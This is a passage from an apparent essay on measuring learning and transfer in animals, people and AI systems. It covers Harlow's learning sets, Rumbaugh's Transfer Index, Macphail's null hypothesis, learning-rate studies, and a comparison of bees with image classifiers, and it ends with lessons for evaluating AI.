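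3. Look for signs of familiarity. Test the system before any practice, with the names removed, and read its reasoning for facts that the prompt did not contain.
4. Check that people or a solver can work out the answers from the information the system receives.
5. Train reference models directly on each target, and keep targets of similar difficulty at every distance.
6. Fix the distances, the amounts of data and the permitted human help before measuring transfer, and keep some targets unused for a later check.

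A mistake in these steps often leaves a recognisable pattern in the results.

| Problem | Typical sign |
|---|---|
| The target was familiar | The control starts high, or improves abruptly after one or two examples |
| The far targets were also harder | The control and the reference models do worse on them too |
| The distance measure was irrelevant | Transfer doesn't decline with distance for any learner |
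| The answer did not follow from the examples | Strong systems and people agree with each other but not with the answer key |
| The target needed no source knowledge | The control does almost as well as the transfer copy |

If an evaluator suspects that a system already knows a task, they can keep the rule and change the symbols, colours and names. A large drop in score suggests that the system had relied on recognising the task, but it could also mean that the new symbols are harder to process. The evaluator can measure the effect of the symbols alone by making the same change to a task that is certainly new. The system was probably familiar with the suspected task only if its score drops much more there than on the new one.

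## What happened when people and animals were ranked by learning and transfer

Psychologists ran into many of these problems long before AI researchers did, when they tried to rank species and people by how fast they learned and how well that learning transferred. They later disputed or withdrew most of the rankings.

### Monkeys that learned to learn

In 1949 the American psychologist Harry Harlow reported an experiment in which monkeys worked through 344 problems. In each problem, the monkey chose between two objects, and the food was always under the same one, whether it stood on the left or the right. After a number of choices, the monkey got a new pair. The first choice in each problem could only be a guess, so the second was the first that could show learning. According to Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, the monkeys' second choice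 was right 52% of the time in the first eight problems and more than 90% of the time in the last 112. Their learning curves on single problems had become much steeper. Harlow called this improvement a learning set. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson had sketched very similar curves in 1942, without data.

A monkey can always get its second choice right by staying with the object it picked first if there was food under it and switching if there wasn't. Many psychologists concluded that the monkeys had discovered this rule. Medin thought a simpler process could be enough. An object that has just been paired with food makes the monkey expect food, and a monkey could learn to pick whichever object makes it expect food. The curves would get steeper under either account, so they can't show which is right.

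Variety in practice seems to matter. In one experiment that Medin describes, monkeys that got ten new problems each day later did better on unfamiliar objects than monkeys that got three new problems and seven repeated ones. In another, three monkeys practised 168 problems with colours before moving on to shapes. Their second choices with shapes were at chance level at first, so they had no head start, but they then improved faster than they had with colours. The experiment had no control condition, and shapes may simply have been easier for them.

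Other researchers soon used learning sets to compare species. *Learning to learn* (Thomas, 2019) describes a graph comparing six species that the psychologist J. M. Warren published in 1965. A rhesus monkey got 85% of second choices right after 400 problems, while a rat and a squirrel got only 60% after 1,800. By 1970 a similar graph covered 16 species, with a child at the top and a tree shrew at the bottom.

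Warren withdrew the idea in 1974. The problems were visual, and primates see colour, depth and detail better than most other mammals, so nobody could tell how much of the rats' poor performance came from their eyesight. Later experiments used smell. In 1998 Bailey and Thomas tested three rats with sets of three scented ping-pong balls. In each set, one ball had a different scent from the other two, and the food the rat could reach was under that ball. On problems 16 to 30, the rats got 87% of second choices right, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

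This result overturns the claim that rats can't learn such problems quickly, but it doesn't show that they learn as well as monkeys, because the task was different. It is also weak evidence that the rats were learning to learn, because their scores fell slightly on the later problems. They averaged 81% on problems 16 to 60, which implies about 78% on problems 31 to 60.

Rankings within the primates also changed with the procedure. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, reviewed a learning-set experiment in which macaques ranked above chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. When they left out the younger animals, gorillas came first in one part of the experiment. In another laboratory, macaques and capuchin monkeys tied when every problem lasted six trials, but macaques were ahead when each problem continued until the animal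 made eight correct choices in a row.

### The Transfer Index

The psychologist Duane Rumbaugh tried to remove such differences by bringing all animals to the same level before testing transfer. Rumbaugh, Bell and Gill, in *Two discrimination test apparatuses for primates*, describe his Transfer Index as a way to assess different primates equitably. An animal first learns which of two objects earns a reward, until it is right about 67% of the time. Then the experimenter switches the reward to the other object without warning and gives the animal 11 more trials. The first of these doesn't count, because the animal can't yet know about the switch. The index is

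$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{percentage correct after the switch}}{\text{percentage correct before the switch}}$$

Rumbaugh repeated the procedure with a stricter criterion of 84% and subtracted the first index from the second. The idea was that extra training would make the switch harder for an animal that had only formed a habit, but easier for one that had understood the situation. Rumbaugh, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (2010), in *The Foundations of Primate Intelligence and Language Skills*, report that extra training before the switch helps apes and other large primates but hinders small ones.

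Deaner and colleagues ranked 11 genera by this difference. Chimpanzees (grouped with bonobos) and gorillas tied for first, followed by orangutans, macaques, guenons, and then capuchins and gibbons, which also tied. Three kinds of lemur came next, and talapoins, which are small African monkeys, came last. The order therefore does not simply follow the family tree from lemurs through monkeys to apes.

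In *Age effects on transfer index performance and executive control in baboons* (Bonté, Kemp and Fagot, 2014), 19 baboons had an average index of 1.05 with the 67% criterion and 0.80 with the 84% criterion. Bonté and colleagues take the difference of −0.25 as a sign that the baboons relied on associations more than on a rule. But most of the difference comes from dividing by a higher criterion. The baboons' accuracy after the switch fell by only 2.9 points, from 70.2% with the 67% criterion to 67.3% with the 84% criterion. The table compares the baboons with three invented animals.

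| Animal | Correct after the switch (67%, 84%) | TI at 67% | TI at 84% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses after every switch | 50%, 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.15 |
| Average baboon | 70.2%, 67.3% | 1.05 | 0.80 | −0.25 |
| Adapts perfectly | 100%, 100% | 1.49 | 1.19 | −0.30 |
| Benefits from training | 60%, 80% | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.06 |

An animal that adapted perfectly after a single trial would get the worst score in the table, below one that guessed. To get a positive difference score, an animal has to raise its accuracy after the switch by at least a quarter when the criterion rises from 67% to 84%. That is impossible for an animal that already scores above 80% after the weaker training, as seven of the 19 baboons did. A positive difference is reasonable evidence that an animal benefits from extra training, but a negative one isn't evidence that extra training does harm. Neither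 the single indices nor the raw percentages have this problem.

Equal starting levels also did not control for age or for how the animals were selected. The baboons' indices at the 67% criterion ranged from 0.61 to 1.29, and young baboons generally did much better than old ones. Comparing young animals of one species with old animals of another could therefore produce a difference due to age rather than species. Selection can also distort a comparison, and Deaner and colleagues excluded Rumbaugh's squirrel monkeys because the five he tested were the best performers in a colony of 40.

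### Macphail's challenge

In 1982 the British psychologist Euan Macphail published a survey of learning experiments with vertebrates. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, restates its conclusion that no experiment had yet demonstrated any difference in intelligence between non-human species. He proposed that psychologists assume there was none until someone proved otherwise.

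Macphail's main argument concerns what psychologists call contextual variables. One species may do worse than another on a task because it is less hungry, sees the objects less well or has wings instead of hands. Experimenters can't solve this by making the conditions equal, since it makes no sense to ask whether a fish and a rat are equally hungry. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman had suggested varying the conditions systematically instead. If one species fails at every level of hunger and another succeeds at most of them, hunger doesn't explain the difference. Macphail noted that researchers rarely did this because it takes so much time.

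A comparison of goldfish and rats shows the danger of concluding from one experiment that a species lacks an ability. When rats used to a large reward suddenly get a small one, they run more slowly than rats that have only ever had the small one. Goldfish in a similar experiment kept swimming at the same speed. Bitterman concluded that fish, unlike rats, don't form expectations. But rats also fail to show the effect under some conditions, such as when the reward is sugar water at the end of a runway. Bitterman's own later experiments also showed that goldfish can learn the kind of association he had thought they lacked.

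*Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, a reply by Roger Thomas, proposes a different control. The experimenter adapts a task to a species, then makes it intellectually harder while keeping the same objects, responses and rewards. If the animal passes the easy version but fails the hard one, poor eyesight or lack of hunger is unlikely to be the cause. Thomas gave rats 300 problems in which they had to pick the odd one out of three objects. They soon did better than chance on the second trial of new problems, but never on the first. This showed that they could perceive the objects and learn which one was rewarded, but had not learned the general idea of oddness. A journal rejected the study, partly because the result was negative. Thomas argued that Macphail was unfair to demand consistent reports of failure when journals rarely publish them.

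Deaner and colleagues answered Macphail by combining many tests. They collected 30 procedures of nine types, including detours, tool use and memory, and estimated a single overall ability for each of 24 primate genera. These estimates correctly identified which genus did better in 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera, and great apes ranked above all other groups. No genus was reliably better at one type of task than its overall ability predicted. Poor eyesight or a dislike of the food might explain a poor result in one experiment, but is unlikely to explain much the same order across such different experiments.

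The figure of 194 overstates how well the method predicts, because the estimates came from the same comparisons it was predicting. Deaner and colleagues also kept only procedures that had found a difference between genera, so their data can't show how often primates perform equally well. Still, this is the best evidence against Macphail among the replies, at least for primates. It doesn't address his claim about animals as distantly related as monkeys and pigeons.

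Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe a case that supports Macphail's view. An animal sees a sample shape and has to choose which of two other shapes matches it. Monkeys that had learned this with two shapes could do it with new ones, while pigeons at first could not. Researchers then made the pigeons peck the sample 20 times before the choices appeared, and trained them with three shapes instead of two. The third shape raised the number of possible layouts from four to 12, which made them harder to memorise. The pigeons' transfer became indistinguishable from the monkeys', including in a condition where both species failed.

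Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrates differ in how carefully the experimenter has to arrange the conditions, but not in kind. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from research on birds that intelligence does vary between species, and *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that primates, but not pigeons, learn categories faster when they only have to attend to one feature. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that Macphail's hypothesis may be impossible to disprove, because a defender can always suggest another condition that did not suit the species that did worse. I think that is a good reason not to accept the hypothesis by default. If a species still fails after a serious search for better conditions, that should count as evidence against it.

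### Do intelligent people learn faster?

Psychologists can compare people's learning speed with their scores on intelligence tests. Woodrow (1946) argued in *The Ability to Learn* that the two are different. People with higher intelligence scores did not improve much more with practice than others, and people who improved a lot at one task did not necessarily improve a lot at another.

The weak correlations are partly a statistical problem with gain scores, which subtract a person's first score from the last. Suppose the first and last tests are equally reliable and have the same spread of scores. If $r$ is the reliability of each test (its correlation with an equivalent test) and $c$ is the correlation between first and last scores, the reliability of the gain is

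$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, the reliability of the improvement score is only 0.5. Subtracting one test score from the other removes most of what they have in common but keeps the errors of both, so two good tests give a poor measure of improvement. If the true correlation between improvement and intelligence were 0.5, the measured correlation would be about 0.34, using an intelligence test with a reliability of 0.9.

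Errors in the first score also distort gains, since someone who is lucky on the first test starts too high and appears to improve too little. A ceiling effect also reduces the gains of people who really do start high, because they have little room to score higher. Since intelligent people tend to start higher, both effects can hide a link between intelligence and improvement. Woodrow's results are therefore good evidence against using raw gains to measure intelligence, but weaker evidence that learning ability and intelligence are unrelated.

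More recent work fits a learning curve to many answers from each student instead of using simple gain scores. Koedinger and colleagues (2023), in *An Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate*, analysed 1.3 million observations from online exercises in maths, science and language courses, from primary school to university. Before practice, students in the lower half got about 55% of answers right and those in the upper half about 75%. But their estimated learning rates were very similar, at about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points, per practice opportunity.

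At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 12 opportunities to reach 80%, while one who starts at 75% needs about three. The second student seems to learn four times as fast when measured by time to threshold, although both have the same learning rate.

The study shows that students can differ greatly in skill even when they differ little in learning rate, so ranking these students by slope alone would miss most of what distinguishes them. It doesn't prove that all people learn equally fast. The exercises gave feedback and help after mistakes, students in the same course are already a selected group, and counting opportunities leaves out the time spent on each one, which may vary between students. Statistical models of this kind also tend to pull the estimates for students with few answers towards the average, which makes students look more alike.

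Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024), in *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, found that bees that did well on one of three learning tasks tended to do well on the others. A common factor explained about half of the variation, both when the tasks used colours and when they used smells. This doesn't contradict Woodrow's result, because the samples were very small (about 29 and 21 bees) and the researchers compared the share of correct choices rather than gains.

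### Far transfer in people

Many nineteenth-century teachers believed that practice in one subject strengthened the mind for others, a doctrine known as formal discipline. Thomas (1999), in *“Learning to learn” in the 1940s*, recounts that the psychologist William James doubted this and tested it on himself and four friends. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported larger experiments. In one, people who practised estimating the areas of rectangles got much better at it, but improved far less with other sizes and shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice on one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

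Research on brain training has found something similar. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies). Training working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, improved people's performance on other memory tasks. But after correcting for publication bias and placebo effects, they found that neither this training nor practice with chess, music or video games had any effect on less closely related abilities such as reasoning.

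If far transfer were the test of general ability, people would often fail it. This may be because people are less general than they think, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue on other grounds. But the test is also flawed for adults. By the age of 20, a person has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and spent many of them remembering, planning and reasoning. Twenty hours of training add less than 0.02% to those waking hours. The control group already has nearly all the relevant experience, so a result of zero shows that the extra practice added little, not that people can't apply what they learn in one field to another.

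Longer and more varied training seems to have broad effects. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence scores by one to five points. Researchers disagree about whether schooling improves general ability or many separate skills that the tests use. Either way, the gain is compatible with the null results for brain training, because a year of school involves far more practice at far more kinds of task.

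Similarly, if fine-tuning a pretrained language model on one narrow task doesn't improve its performance on distant tasks, the model may already have learned from pretraining whatever that task could teach it. A weaker model may still have something to learn from the task, which could be another reason OpenAI's Babbage gained more from practice than the larger Davinci.

### Bees and image classifiers

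Comparing an animal with a machine adds the problem of inherited knowledge. guicost compared honeybees with image-classification programs to check an assumption used in forecasting AI, that a machine needs roughly as much computation as a brain to do the same task. The comparison was posted on the forum LessWrong after guicost's internship at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

The data on bees came from an experiment that Shaowu Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture, then chose among four others, and got sugar water if it landed on the right one. For three days, the right picture was identical to the sample. Then the researchers tested whether the bees would choose a different picture of the same type as the sample. The types were star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The bees chose the matching type about 60% of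 the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

guicost compared this with an image classifier that Kwonjoon Lee and colleagues published in 2019. It sees one example of each of five categories and then classifies new pictures with an accuracy of 72.8%. By guicost's estimate, the bees' 60% with four options is equivalent to about 55% with five, so the classifier was actually more accurate, even though guicost had picked the least accurate model on a public list.

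The classifier used about 20 million arithmetic operations per picture. For the bee, guicost started from a million neurons and a billion connections, and multiplied these numbers by estimates of the computation needed to simulate each neuron and connection. It assumed that a third of the brain was relevant and that a choice takes five seconds. This gives 20 billion operations per choice, 1,000 times as many as the classifier used per picture.

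That ratio is extremely uncertain. It ranges from about 17 to 90,000 if I use the lowest and highest values in guicost's ranges for neurons and connections. The five seconds are also a guess, and if the bees decided in one second, the central estimate would be 200. The count leaves out both the computation used to train the classifier and the evolution that shaped the bee.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the comparison was biased against the bees. A bee also uses its eyes for other things, such as detecting movement and judging distance, while the classifier only has to classify. Bees can probably handle a wider range of pictures as well. And a bee may recognise the right picture but fly somewhere else, so it might choose correctly 60% of the time even if it could tell the pictures apart 90% of the time. Shah adjusted the forecast for an AI system able to transform society.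 He roughly guessed that it would need 20 times less computation than a human brain, not the 1,000 times less suggested by extrapolating directly from bees.

The bees' eyesight may have limited them more than their ability to form categories did, which is Macphail's objection again. guicost estimates that each picture looked to them like a grid of only 20 by 20 points, and they also scored about 60% when they only had to find an identical picture. A test with larger pictures could check whether eyesight was the limit.

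guicost thinks that bees learn from far fewer examples than classifiers do, but acknowledges that evolution may have given bees relevant knowledge. The researchers can inspect the classifier's training pictures, but they have no such record of what the bee knew before the experiment. In Chollet's terms, nobody knows the bee's priors, so nobody can calculate its learning efficiency.

An evaluator could choose a task that evolution can't have prepared the animal for, but the animal's brain may be badly suited to it. People, for instance, use vastly more computation than a desktop computer to add two numbers, but this is a poor measure of how efficiently they think. guicost hoped that the picture task was a reasonable compromise, and noted that bees were no better with flowers than with landscapes. This is only weak evidence that inherited knowledge of flowers did not help, because two of the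 four categories were very similar flowers, which made them harder to tell apart.

### What carries over to AI systems

A talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, recommends that AI researchers adopt experimental methods from the study of babies and animals. Systematically varying the test conditions is probably the most useful of these methods, and it is far easier with software. Retraining pigeons under new conditions takes months, but an experimenter can run copies of one model with several prompts, answer formats and harnesses in a day. The pigeons' 20 pecks closely resemble a harness change in ARC-AGI-3, where models did much better once the harness kept their earlier reasoning.

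Thomas's control can likewise rule out an unfamiliar format as the cause of a model's failure. Comparing first and second trials is useful too. A system that already knows a general rule should succeed on the first trial of a new problem, while one that only learns quickly from feedback should start at chance and succeed on the second. Evaluators should also publish failures, because successes alone can't show where a system's abilities end.

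The animal studies also support using many different tests. A single procedure ranked macaques above apes, but 30 procedures together ranked apes first. When many tests agree about a language model, though, the reason may be that its training data covered all of them, an explanation that doesn't apply to the monkeys in Harlow's experiments.

Some of the psychologists' difficulties largely disappear with AI. Evaluators don't have to control for hunger, and they can use an exact copy of a model as the control, while an experimenter with rats has to use different rats. They can also repeat a model's first encounter with a task as often as necessary, which is impossible with an animal that remembers it. But researchers can learn something about a species from a few monkeys because its members have similar brains. A result for one model doesn't carry over in this way to the developer's next model,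 or even to the same weights in another harness.

Findings about how people learn are a poor guide to the numbers to expect from AI. Koedinger and colleagues found similar learning rates among students with similar brains and schooling, but two AI systems can differ in design, and by factors of thousands in size and training. Brief practice at one task rarely makes people much worse at unrelated ones, but fine-tuning a model on maths problems can make it much worse at following instructions. Evaluators therefore have to measure negative transfer in AI systems directly, even where research on people suggests it is negligible.
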